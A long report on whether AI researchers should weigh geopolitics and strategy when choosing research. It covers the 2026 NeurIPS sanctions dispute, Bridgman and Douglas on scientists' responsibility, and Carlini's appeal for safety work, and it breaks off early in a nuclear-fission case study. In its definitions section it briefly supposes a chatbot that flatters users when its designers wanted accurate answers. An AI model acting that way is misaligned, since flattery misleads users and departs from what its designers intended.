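# Whether AI researchers should weigh geopolitics and strategy when choosing what to research

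## The choice AI researchers face

Technical researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) decide, within limits, which problems to work on, who to work for, whose funding to accept and whether to publish their results. They disagree about what should guide these decisions. Some think researchers should ask which work would most improve long-run outcomes, which requires considering rivalry between states, competition between companies and how others will use the work. Others think a researcher's job is to do good technical work, and that the larger questions belong to managers, governments and specialists in strategy. Physicists and biologists had this argument long before AI researchers did.

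A *research path* is the technical work a researcher pursues, along with their choices about where to work, whose funding to take and whether to publish. A *strategic consideration* is a reason for or against a research path that depends on how other people, companies or states will respond to its results. For example, a researcher might decide against developing a method because it would help a competitor catch up. A *geopolitical consideration* is a strategic consideration about relations between states, such as rivalry, military use or treaties.

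*Capabilities research* is meant to make AI systems able to do more, such as write longer computer programs without help. *Safety research* is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, though the actual effects of either kind of research can differ from the intended ones. Much safety research concerns *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue the aims and follow the rules its designers intend. A chatbot that flatters its users when its designers wanted accurate answers has a small failure of alignment. A *frontier lab* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. *Deployment* means putting an AI system into real use.

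### Who decides what

AI researchers decide what to study, whom to work for, whose funding to accept, what to publish, and whether to stop a line of work. How much freedom they have in each decision depends heavily on their job.

A doctoral student usually works on problems that an adviser understands and has a grant to cover, so choosing an adviser largely determines the topic and funder. Finding an adviser is harder for unusual subjects. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warns that anyone who wants to study large strategic questions at a university must first find an adviser willing to help develop them. Students also have little choice about publishing, because they need papers to show employers, and dropping a project halfway can set them back a year or more. Their options widen abruptly at graduation. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn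 between promise politics* describes Chinese doctoral students at American universities deciding between employers in the two countries. Ant Group, Taobao and the video platform Kuaishou have run booths at an American-based conference to recruit them. One University of Texas student's impression was that 70% of the AI researchers in the student's own circle stay in the United States and 30% return to China.

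A professor with a permanent post can change topic, turn down a funder, leave a result unpublished or abandon a line of work without losing the job. But professors still need money for students and computing, and grant committees reward publication. Geopolitics also narrows the choice of collaborators, and some researchers already weigh it, if only to stay out of trouble. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), a computer scientist at a large public American university, whose research is all in the public domain, describes being very careful about contact with Chinese colleagues for fear of unwanted scrutiny. Ren Mengye of New York University adds that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university.

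At a frontier lab, the company sets the goals, owns the results and decides what to release, so an employee's real choices are which company to join, which team to ask for, and when to resign. In return, the employee works on the most capable systems and has some influence over them. 80,000 Hours tells would-be strategy researchers that they will have less say in how the technology develops than technical safety staff at a major AI company. All of these researchers make their big decisions rarely and early, so those who consider strategy only once a project is under way will have lost most of their options.

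### One result, several users

Who uses a piece of AI research can matter even when the work itself is mathematics and code. In 2017, Google researchers publicly presented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and companies in the United States and China built competing products on it. Had Google kept the design secret, that competition would have been quite different, though the mathematics would have been the same. Ideas have since flowed from China too. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that innovations from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from Alibaba's Qwen models have changed practice across the industry.

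Or suppose that a researcher finds a way to train a model with half the computation. If one frontier lab keeps the method to itself, it in effect doubles its computing power while its rivals gain nothing. If the researcher publishes the method, every lab gets the same gain, so the leader's relative advantage stays roughly the same and all of them reach any given level of ability sooner. The method would also help a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips. *Bridging the divide* (Chik, 2026) lists export controls on high-end semiconductors among the measures that divide Washington and Beijing, and a technique that halves the need for chips partly defeats the purpose of such controls.

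A program that finds security flaws in software is *dual use*, meaning that the same method can serve beneficial and harmful ends. The software's maintainers can repair the flaws if they run the program first, but a foreign intelligence service that runs it first has a way in. Researchers can't tell from the code which will happen first, because that depends on who gets the program and how quickly repairs reach users.

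### The dispute over NeurIPS in 2026

States bring geopolitics into AI research whether or not researchers raise it. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, describes the contest between American and Chinese models as "essentially a proxy competition for talent". The study found that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States (reported in Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). In March 2026 this competition affected the field's main academic conference.

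A California foundation runs the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which began in 1987. Its main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 of them, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Acceptance can establish a young researcher's career. China passed the United States in 2025 as the largest source of papers presented at the conference, and Tsinghua University in Beijing replaced Google as the institution with the most papers, according to a count cited by The Wire China.

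On March 23 the NeurIPS foundation released its handbook for the 2026 conference. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the handbook barred anyone representing an organization under US sanctions from "services", including peer review and publication. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a clause that covered the Specially Designated Nationals list, a US Treasury blacklist, and people the organizers reasonably believed to have ties to anyone on it. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, notes that the conference had already refused papers from entities on this list, which the Treasury often uses against militants and drug traffickers.

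The trouble arose because the handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that covers many other kinds of restriction. Anyone who used it to check who was barred would have found a good part of the Chinese technology industry. Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026) named Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference, and the chip maker SMIC among the excluded companies. The rule excluded papers based on their authors' employers, regardless of content, so even a proof about the convergence of an algorithm could be barred.

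Chinese scientific societies responded within two days. On March 25, the China Computer Federation called on researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting to it, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. The Chinese Association of Automation followed on March 26. On March 27, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, stopped funding travel to the conference. A CAST commentary, quoted in AFP's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026), accused the organizers of "political sycophancy".

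Researchers outside China also objected. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to any listed institution, refused to referee papers. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, thought the rule as first worded would have been "pointless and self-destructive". Yasser Roudi of King's College London asked whether the organizers had even requested an exemption from the Treasury.

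The organizers backed down on March 27, soon after CAST's announcement. NeurIPS (2026) explained that the link led to a tool covering far more than the conference was legally required to enforce, blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and apologized. The ban on Specially Designated Nationals remained. The foundation still had to obey American law, and some researchers concluded that it should move abroad.

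Similar mistakes have been made and reversed before. In 2019, according to AFP, the engineering society IEEE backed down from restrictions on Huawei researchers after protests in China. In 2004, according to The Transmitter, the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries.

The China Computer Federation accepted the apology but CAST did not, according to Dagens' *China boycotts US AI conference*, which draws on reporting in *Nature*. CAST's penalty is narrower than "boycott" suggests. Under its *Statement* (2026), applicants for CAST's own projects may not list NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements, but CAST will still recognize the papers' academic influence if a national society has evaluated them. The effect on individuals went beyond those terms. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the reviewing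 in earlier years told The Wire China in April that many colleagues had decided not to submit, for fear that a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Choosing where to publish had become a geopolitical decision for them, whatever they thought about the place of geopolitics in science.

The dispute fits a longer decline in collaboration. AI partnerships between Chinese and American researchers peaked in 2019, according to an analysis of 1.4 million publications by Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney. Governments have also kept adding restrictions. On October 19, 2026, Washington sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of trade secrets about Google's AI technology, an allegation that China's commerce ministry rejects. A week later, the ministry proposed rules on trade secrets. According to *Sanctions Update* (2026), a bulletin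 from the law firm Steptoe, if the ministry found that a foreign organization had infringed Chinese trade secrets, it could bar the organization's staff from entering the country and revoke their work permits.

### Four positions

None of this settles what a researcher should do. For example, a doctoral student who had found the training method described above, which halves the computation, would still have to decide whether to publish it, take it to a frontier lab, or drop it and work on something else.

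The student may leave strategy to others. If the method works and is interesting, the student writes it up, and companies and governments deal with what follows. The physicist Percy Bridgman defended a freedom of this kind for scientists in the 1940s, and the philosopher Heather Douglas has since argued against it. A similar view is common among working developers. Pak-Sun Ting, who runs a company that built a Cantonese language model, told Chik that civilians should keep working together across borders as long as governments allow it. But the position is harder to hold in a pure form than it looks. Ting also called such collaboration a "small undercurrent to help go against geopolitics", which is a geopolitical reason for doing it.

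The student may instead use strategy only to rule out some work, and choose among the rest by curiosity and skill. The ethics code in the current NeurIPS handbook (2026) works roughly this way. It requires authors to consider foreseeable ways their technology could injure or kill people, including through misuse, and it excludes research whose "primary goal" is to make weapons more lethal. The student's method passes easily. A general technique later used in a missile would also pass, because lethality was never its primary goal. The code does not cover which company or country a result would strengthen.

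A more demanding position is that researchers should also consider strategy when choosing among permissible projects. The student would then have to estimate who would adopt the method first, whether faster progress would leave less time for safety research, and whether someone else would publish the same idea within months. The extent to which someone else would do the same work is called its *replaceability*. Considering strategy doesn't always lead to caution. A student who fears that China will build the most powerful systems first may conclude that the method should go straight to an American lab, while one who fears the race itself may withhold it.

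Finally, the student may agree that strategy should decide the matter but doubt that a doctoral student is the person to judge it. The student then defers to someone chosen for strategic judgment, such as a research director, a funder or a specialist. Unlike a student who leaves strategy alone, this one will seek strategic advice and change topic if the advice is good. 80,000 Hours estimates that probably only dozens of people work full-time on the broadest strategic questions about AI, and acknowledges that their conclusions are hard to check because many of the systems they theorize about do not exist yet. It recommends the work as a career but does not ask technical researchers to follow the specialists' conclusions.

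The cases in this report test six questions about this choice. The first is whether scientists can hold back dangerous work together, as in nuclear fission and mirror life (hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules). The second is whether safety research can speed up deployment, and the case is training from human feedback. The third uses interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, to examine whether good researchers are good judges of strategy. The fourth, on censorship and military funding, is whether alignment research stays beneficial when governments use it. The fifth concerns the frontier labs, and whether a rival's likely progress is a good reason to keep building. The last is whether researchers can choose technical work, such as verification, that makes an international agreement on AI possible.

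## The argument for weighing strategy and the argument for leaving it to others

The argument that AI researchers should weigh strategy has four premises.

1. *Difference.* The research paths open to a researcher differ in their long-run effects, partly because companies and states will respond to the results in different ways.
2. *Foresight.* Researchers can foresee some of these differences.
3. *Freedom.* Researchers have some freedom to choose among the paths.
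4. *Gap.* No one else reliably makes the choice for them with the long-run effects in mind.
5. Therefore, researchers should give strategic considerations some weight when they choose.

Suppose a doctoral student has a training method that halves the computation required. The student is free to publish it or give it to one lab, and can see in advance who would gain from each choice. The adviser cares about the thesis and the lab cares about its lead, but neither is responsible for comparing how the two choices would affect everyone else.

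The conclusion leaves open how much weight strategy should get, so a researcher could accept it and still let curiosity decide most cases. It still depends on a moral assumption missing from the list, that people should take account of the foreseeable effects of their choices on others. Almost everyone accepts this as a general rule, but some scientists have claimed an exemption from it.

### Bridgman's exemption

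Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, defended the exemption in his 1947 essay "Scientists and Social Responsibility". Many physicists felt guilty about the atomic bomb at the time. "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God," Bridgman told *Time*. "He put the facts there." He disagreed with his former student Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb's design and who said that physicists had "known sin" in a 1947 lecture published as *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948).

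Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, reconstructs the reasoning behind this remark. Bridgman took social responsibility to mean a moral duty to ensure that society uses scientific discoveries well. If scientists owed society this duty, society could demand that they perform it and punish them if they failed. Bridgman thought a free society has no such claim on anyone's labor, because it is only a collection of individuals, each with a right to be left alone and no right to a neighbor's work. He also thought the demand would ruin science, because understanding nature takes everything a person has, so the scientist "can dare to accept no handicaps". He wanted politicians and officials to control discoveries instead, by deciding what to fund and what to regulate.

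Bridgman therefore rejected the moral assumption, at least for scientists at work. He also rejected *Gap*, because he thought policymakers already had the job.

Bridgman's own conduct was less detached. In 1939 he issued a public statement against exchanging scientific information with totalitarian countries. A critic quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Bridgman Errs as Scientist, Democrat* objected that science can never be the property of any one nation. In 1942, according to Jalloh, Bridgman told Oppenheimer that he was dissatisfied with his war work and wanted something more intensive. He then measured how uranium and plutonium behave under enormous pressure, and his results contributed to the type of bomb dropped on Nagasaki. In 1946, before the American nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll, he warned the physicist Hans Bethe that the public might turn against science if it learned that scientists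 had taken a huge risk without checking every safeguard.

Jalloh reconciles Bridgman's words with his actions by arguing that he objected to compulsion. On this reading, scientists may choose to serve a war effort or to worry about the bomb, but no one may require them to. If Jalloh is right, Bridgman's position is weaker than it first appears, because it leaves AI researchers free to weigh geopolitics, as he did himself, and denies only that they are obliged to.

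### Douglas's reply

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), the philosopher Heather Douglas answers Bridgman by asking when a job can excuse someone from an ordinary duty. A *general responsibility* is a duty everyone has, such as not creating unreasonable risks for others. A *role responsibility* is a duty that comes with a position, such as a scientist's duty to report data honestly, respond to valid criticism and review other scientists' papers.

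Taking on a role usually adds duties without removing any. New parents owe their children special care and still owe everyone else what they owed before. Defense lawyers are an exception. Douglas thinks most people who learned of someone's past crime would have a duty to report it, but a lawyer who learns of it from a client does not. This is acceptable only because courts are adversarial, so the lawyer's job is to take the client's side and other people have the job of uncovering the crime. Scientists could claim a similar exemption only if someone else had the job of looking for harm in their research.

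Douglas then explains that scientists would be exempt from the blame other people bear for some effects they did not intend. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, Douglas calls people *reckless* if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and *negligent* if they create one without knowing it but should have known. Someone who burns the brush off a field in a dry summer is reckless if they realize that the fire may spread, and negligent if they never think of the danger. Similarly, a researcher who releases a program that finds security flaws in software is reckless if they know that the maintainers can't repair the flaws in time, and negligent if they never ask whether the maintainers can.

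People are usually expected to foresee what a reasonable person would foresee in the same situation. Douglas thinks this standard is easier to apply to scientists than to the general public, because scientists belong to close communities that constantly discuss the implications of their work. A researcher can hardly claim not to have known about a risk that colleagues were already worrying about.

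Douglas points out that no one really believes knowledge is valuable enough to outweigh all this, though Bridgman's defenders might say it is. We refuse to test chemicals on children, even though doing so would teach us a great deal about the chemicals' effects. Nor can outsiders repair the harm afterward, because they have little control over how an idea is used once it is public. Scientists also make many of the important choices during the work itself, when they adjust a method or interpret a doubtful measurement, and these choices may not appear in the published paper. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, physicists on the project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Bethe worked out that it could not. Douglas doubts that anyone outside the project could have thought to check.

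Scientists must either carry these duties themselves or hand over control of their work to people who will. To relieve scientists of the duties, society would have to appoint overseers who followed each project at every stage, understood it, and had the power to change it. An ethics board that approves a plan once, before the work begins, would not be enough. Scientists supervised this closely would lose the autonomy that Bridgman wanted to protect.

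Jalloh defends Bridgman by comparing science to chess. A player who makes a weak move to teach an opponent something may be a good teacher, but is to that extent failing as a chess player. Likewise, only scientific values can justify a decision made purely as a scientist. This is plausible for judging evidence, since nobody should accept a false result because it is politically convenient. It is much less plausible for choosing a research path, which is more like deciding whether to play chess and for which club, a decision the rules of chess don't settle.

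Douglas's argument also has a limit, because recklessness and negligence concern unreasonable risks. It shows that researchers should use strategy to rule some work out, but not that they must pick whichever acceptable project would do the most good. Douglas says that most research should continue, sometimes with changes, and that a case for forbidding a line of inquiry is very hard to make. The more demanding position requires a duty to do good as well as a duty to avoid harm. *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* (Douglas, 2021) notes that recent statements of scientists' responsibilities include an expectation that they benefit humanity, but that doesn't show the expectation is justified.

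### When managers set the agenda

Douglas wrote about scientists who direct their own work. At a frontier lab, the company sets the agenda, so an engineer there has already given up the autonomy that scientists in Douglas's dilemma risk losing. This leaves open whether the engineer has also given up the responsibility.

The comparison with the defense lawyer suggests that researchers can leave strategy to others only if someone else has the job of looking for harm, enough information to find it, and the authority to act. Managers at a lab have the authority, but their information is worse because they depend on engineers to tell them, for example, that a change in training has made a model's behavior harder to predict. Looking for harm is also at best part of their job, since they have to ship products and keep up with rivals. Unlike a court, which has a prosecutor to argue against the defense,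 a company has nobody whose whole job is to argue the public's side against its plans, unless it creates such a post and gives it real power.

So the dilemma fails for the employee, but this does little to support leaving strategy to others. Douglas assumes that scientists who lose control of their work also lose responsibility for it. An employee can lose control and keep some of the responsibility, because no one else has taken it over. Douglas compares a scientist's duty of care to a driver's. The comparison also holds for employees, since a delivery driver must brake for pedestrians even when a dispatcher plans the route. Similarly, the engineer is not to blame for the company's overall direction but is still responsible for the remaining choices, such as whether to stay and what to report to managers.

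Besides a manager, a researcher might defer to the nation. Jacob Bronowski, a mathematician and writer on science, argued in *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist* (1956) that the public is wrong to tell scientists that they should not have invented or disclosed something, because such decisions belong to the nation. He wrote that the one scientist who had made such decisions himself was Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, and that hardly anyone admired him for it.

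Bronowski is right that a scientist should not override an elected government's decision. But most choices among AI research paths don't conflict with any such decision. No government has decided whether a particular graduate should work on chatbots or on software security, and both jobs are legal, so deferring to the government doesn't settle the choice.

### Sharing the responsibility within a group

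Scientists have a duty to produce knowledge and to align their research with what society needs, and a team can do both well even when one person can't. Vincenzo Politi, in *The collective responsibilities of science* (2024), argues that research groups should carry these responsibilities and divide the work among their members. Researchers rarely work alone, so it would be wasteful for each of them to become a part-time expert on export controls.

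Politi borrows an example from the philosopher Stephanie Collins. A swimmer is drowning, and five sunbathers can save the swimmer only by launching a motorboat together. One of them, Laura, knows how to carry out a rescue, so she gives each of the others a task, and they do it because she told them to. This turns the five strangers into an organized group, which can have duties that none of its members could perform alone.

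Politi argues that the people other than Laura still have to think. They keep what Collins calls *membership duties*, which are to check whether the person with the special task is doing it and to step in if not. In an AI research group of ten, one member might study who is likely to use the group's results and how quickly. The other nine would pass on what they know, listen to the advice, and object if the adviser turned out to be incompetent or silent. This is close to deferring to a specialist, except that the others also supervise the specialist.

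Politi's proposal corrects the original argument's conclusion that every researcher must weigh strategy personally. Researchers need only make sure that their group does. The proposal suits a university team or a single company, but it is harder to apply to the whole field, whose members work for competing companies in rival countries and have no common way of reaching decisions. In a group that large, each person can also reason that their own contribution makes no difference, which philosophers call the problem of insignificant hands. Politi cites a more hopeful comparison by the philosopher Janet Kourany, who likens scientific communities to labor unions because a refusal that would be futile from one scientist could be effective from all of them.

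### What the duty would require

Even if a researcher or group accepts the duty, it is still unclear what they should do. In *Socially Responsible Science* (2023), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reviewed philosophers' many calls for science to be socially responsible and found that these calls often mean different things. They argue that a useful account has to specify who is responsible, to whom, for what, and whether the duty is legally enforceable, morally binding or only an ideal.

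Without those details, almost any project passes, since nearly all research benefits someone and scientists routinely say so in grant applications. Nor does a general commitment to justice help someone choose between studying a disease, reducing pollution and developing clean energy. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also doubt that individual scientists could meet a broad duty, since they have little control over funding, the direction of research or the uses of their results. Scientists can still share data, think about consequences and speak up for certain lines of work. The point about control is a fair objection to *Freedom*, because a researcher can't be to blame for failing to steer an entire field.

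But researchers can weigh strategy without trying to steer a field. Most of the objection doesn't apply to narrow choices, such as which of two jobs to take or whether to publish a method or keep it within one company. De Melo-Martín and Intemann themselves recommend replacing general appeals with specific duties that particular people owe to particular groups. For example, a security researcher could have a duty to a program's users to warn its maintainers before publishing a flaw. The question of which project would be best for the world over fifty years is still too vague to be covered by a duty like that.

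### Carlini's appeal to language-model researchers

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, used a keynote at the Conference on Language Models in October 2025 to try to change what AI researchers work on. The written version, *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025), describes a brief look through that year's papers. About 80% were about making language models better. About 20% had something to do with safety on a very generous count, and about 10% on a stricter one. The proportions were similar the year before. Carlini argued that if things went badly over the next five years, it would not be because too few people had worked on making models better.

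This was one person's quick count at one conference, but a much larger study gives a similar impression. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, used software to classify the main research questions of about 102,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024, and found that 12% concerned society or ethics. The figure was 8% for teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers, and 35% for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars. The study's category is broader than Carlini's because it includes uses of AI in health care and against misinformation, so the share devoted to safety alone must be smaller. Neither count shows that the balance is wrong, since a field could need four people building for every one checking. But the counts are relevant to *Gap* because nobody appears to have chosen this division of effort.

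Carlini had already changed course. Two or three years earlier, Carlini worked almost entirely on known security problems, such as images altered so that a model mistakes a cat for guacamole. About half of Carlini's time now goes to risks that Carlini would once have dismissed as science fiction, including how well language models can automate cyberattacks and how to stop people from using them to make biological weapons. The right balance depends on how far the technology will go. Carlini would tell people to work on present harms if progress were about to stall, but the longer-term risks would deserve more attention if models were two years from doing any job a person can do. In late 2025 Carlini found both futures plausible, so dividing the time in half is sensible.

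In the talk, Carlini asked people who improve models to consider safety work that suits them, but did not urge everyone to work on the same thing. Carlini saw no need for people working on present harms to switch to future ones, or the reverse. People are good at different things, Carlini pointed out, and will do worse work if moved to an arbitrary problem. Carlini has no training in economics and so won't write about the job market, but hopes that an economist who has moved into machine learning will.

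The best objection came from a cryptographer, after a talk Carlini had given two months earlier at CRYPTO, a cryptography conference. The cryptographer asked why anyone there should work on AI safety, since cryptographers hadn't made the problem, and wanted to get on with "nicely scoped math proofs". Carlini admitted he had no great counterargument. But the language-model researchers in his later audience couldn't use the same excuse, because they had made the problem.

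How the two audiences differ depends on which duty is at stake. The cryptographer's proofs endanger no one, so Douglas's account of recklessness and negligence doesn't apply to them, and only a duty to help would. Such duties exist. As Jalloh notes in passing, whoever is nearest to a drowning child should save the child, regardless of profession. But a cryptographer is one of many thousands of possible rescuers, and the rescue could take an entire career and might not work. It seems reasonable to admire a cryptographer who switches and not to blame one who doesn't. A researcher whose own work makes models more capable has weaker grounds for declining.

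### Pressure and opinion inside the field

Researchers who raise such questions may be worse off for it. In *Abstracted Away*, three graduate students at Cornell and Stanford describe their own experience (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026). In their first month of graduate school, each was working to advance AI capabilities when news reports described military uses of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They also read a study that traced links between academic research on computer vision and surveillance. They began asking colleagues how they reconciled their work with such uses.

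Fellow students were curious but kept an emotional distance. Senior researchers encouraged the three to build more ethical versions of the same technologies, and some warned that becoming known as "merely" the "ethics person" could lead others to overlook their computing skills. The three felt cared for and thought the advice was kindly meant, but their questions "felt impermissible" in many of the research settings around them. They eventually found people to talk to in a group based at Stanford's education school.

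Their account covers three people who went looking for others with the same concerns, so it can't show how common the experience is. It does show how the pressure can work without any ban or threat. A mentor who gives honest advice about getting hired can teach a student that strategic questions are bad for a career. This pressure weakens *Freedom*, particularly for the youngest researchers. It also weakens *Gap* as an excuse, because a field that discourages these questions will produce few specialists to answer them.

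Surveys suggest that geopolitics is not at the front of most researchers' minds. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analyzed answers from 4,260 people whom they surveyed in June and July 2024. Of these, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or are in balance with them, and only 9% thought that the risks are greater. The survey also asked what one thing worried them most about AI, and 3,718 people answered in their own words. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, lists all the categories into which the team sorted the replies:

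| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Absent or shifting responsibility | 3.0% |
| Geopolitics | 0.2% |

The figure for geopolitics represents about seven people. It almost certainly understates interest in the subject, because respondents could name only one greatest worry, and the team's example of an answer about malicious use mentions armed forces. The survey also had a response rate of 7.6% and was only in English, and only 8% of the respondents who named their country were from China. Still, the most common worries are about what other people will do with AI, and a researcher who chooses a topic because of such a worry is weighing strategy, even if they don't call it that.

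Researchers can worry about how others use AI without feeling responsible for it. *Elusive technologies, elusive responsibilities*, a study of basic AI research in Germany, used focus groups with 21 researchers and found they had trouble explaining what they were responsible for. They tended to mention other people in the field and factors beyond their control. This is partly justified, since the uses of basic research may be decades away. But researchers would also be likely to answer this way if they all assumed that somebody else was dealing with the problem.

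### Comparing two paths with numbers

Rough arithmetic shows how much depends on foresight. One simple way to score a research path is:

Worth = chance of success × months the result comes sooner × value per month

Suppose a researcher can either improve an existing tool for finding errors in AI-written code (path A) or look for a much more reliable way to make AI systems follow instructions (path B). Path A has an even chance of success, and success would bring the improvement three months sooner than it would otherwise come. Path B will probably fail, but success would bring the result two years sooner, and each month gained would be worth twice as much as a month gained on path A.

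| Path | Chance of success | Months sooner | Value per month | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 24 | 2 | 4.8 |
| B, if it may do harm | 0.1 | 24 | 0.4 on average | 0.96 |

In the first two rows, path B is worth more than three times as much as path A. Even if the researcher is a poor fit for path B, its chance of success would have to fall to about 3% before path A caught up. Now suppose the researcher considers who else would want AI systems that reliably follow instructions. A government could use them to watch its citizens with far fewer staff. The researcher decides that there is a 60% chance that each month is worth +2 and a 40% chance that it is worth −2. The average is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, which lowers path B's worth to 0.96, less than path A's.

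The ranking reversed because of a judgment about how other people would behave, not because the science changed. Path B comes out ahead only if the chance that it is beneficial is above about 66%, so a slightly different judgment would reverse the ranking again. Few people could explain why they put the chance at 60% rather than 70%, and a talented engineer may be no better at this than anyone else.

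The comparison is also unfair to path B, because the researcher considered possible harm only from the more ambitious project. The error-finding tool might do harm too, perhaps by making companies confident enough to use AI-written code where they shouldn't. If path A also has a 60% chance of being worth +1 a month and a 40% chance of −1, its worth drops from 1.5 to 0.3, and path B is ahead again. A researcher who looks for strategic dangers only in ambitious projects will be biased toward less ambitious ones.

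### Cluelessness

Oppenheimer said in 1947 that no scientist can hope to judge what research will finally do for other people, except that sound research will produce knowledge. Physicists can discover their mistakes by experiment, often within months, but there is no comparable way to catch an error in a theory about how to secure peace. Oppenheimer did not object to scientists taking responsibility for the results of their work, but he expected it to achieve little and feared that at worst it would give them an excuse to meddle in subjects they had never studied.

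Philosophers call the general problem *cluelessness*. James Lenman raised it in 2000 as an objection to judging acts by their consequences. He argued that most of an act's effects lie in the distant future and can't be predicted, and that they may be far larger than the effects we can predict. In 2016 Hilary Greaves distinguished an easy form of the problem from a hard one. In the easy form, an act such as helping a stranger across the road may change the course of history, but there is no reason to expect the change to be good rather than bad, so the unknown effects cancel out and we can judge the act by its foreseeable effects. In the hard form, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect both large benefits and large harms, and no reliable way to weigh them. Path B looks like the hard form, because more obedient AI systems would plausibly both prevent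 accidents and strengthen dictators.

One reply is that ignoring strategy doesn't avoid the problem, because the researcher's choice will have effects whether or not anyone thought about them. This is true, but it gives no reason to think about the effects if doing so is useless. A better reply is that foresight is a matter of degree. The student with the new training method doesn't know what AI will be like in fifty years, but does know that publishing the method will make it available to every lab. Douglas's standard requires researchers to consider only what a reasonable colleague would foresee. A skeptic can correctly answer that the distant effects may still outweigh the near ones, but that is equally true of ordinary decisions, such as choosing a school for one's children.

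Another reply is to use a range of probabilities where a single figure would be falsely precise. Suppose the researcher can say only that path B has between a 45% and a 75% chance of being beneficial. Path B is then worth between −0.48 and 2.4. Path A's worth, 1.5, falls inside that range, so neither path ranks above the other. Some philosophers conclude that either choice is then permissible, in which case the researcher may as well follow curiosity and skill. But if the range were 70% to 90%, path B would be worth between 1.92 and 3.84, which is more than path A throughout. Whether researchers are clueless therefore depends on the particular choice, and they can't tell without at least a rough attempt to answer the strategic question.

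Uncertainty can also be a reason to investigate. If the researcher could find out for certain whether path B was beneficial before choosing, there would be a 60% chance of taking path B, worth 4.8, and a 40% chance of taking path A, worth 1.5. The average is 3.48, more than double the worth of choosing path A without investigating. Nobody can be certain about world politics, but even partial information may be worth the time it takes to gather, such as a week spent talking to people who know how governments buy software, when the alternative is two years on the wrong project.

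Carlini recommends writing if-then statements before the evidence arrives, for questions that can't be settled in advance. Carlini's example is to support the open release of language models as long as they can't easily help someone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. A researcher starting on path B could write down which events would be a reason to stop, such as a police force adopting the method for mass surveillance for the first time. This doesn't require forecasting the next fifty years, and it makes the event harder to explain away when it happens.

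## Nuclear fission and mirror life: scientists who held back research

In 1939 and 1940, physicists tried to keep results on nuclear fission from Germany while they carried on with the research, and several of them later helped build the bomb. Since 2024, biologists have tried to stop work towards mirror life because they want nobody to build a mirror organism at all. The doctoral student with the new training method would follow the physicists by taking it to one lab and keeping quiet about it, or the biologists by dropping it.

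### Szilard's request and the French refusal

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might make a power station or a bomb possible. In January 1939 nobody knew whether each split released enough neutrons for this to happen.

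Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how Szilard suggested in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only among trusted laboratories. Leading British physicists thought a chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind.

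Fission gave Szilard a possible mechanism for a chain reaction. In New York he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled this many years later in "Reminiscences", in *The Intellectual Migration*. By his account, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down something that probably wouldn't happen, while he took it to mean preparing as if it would.

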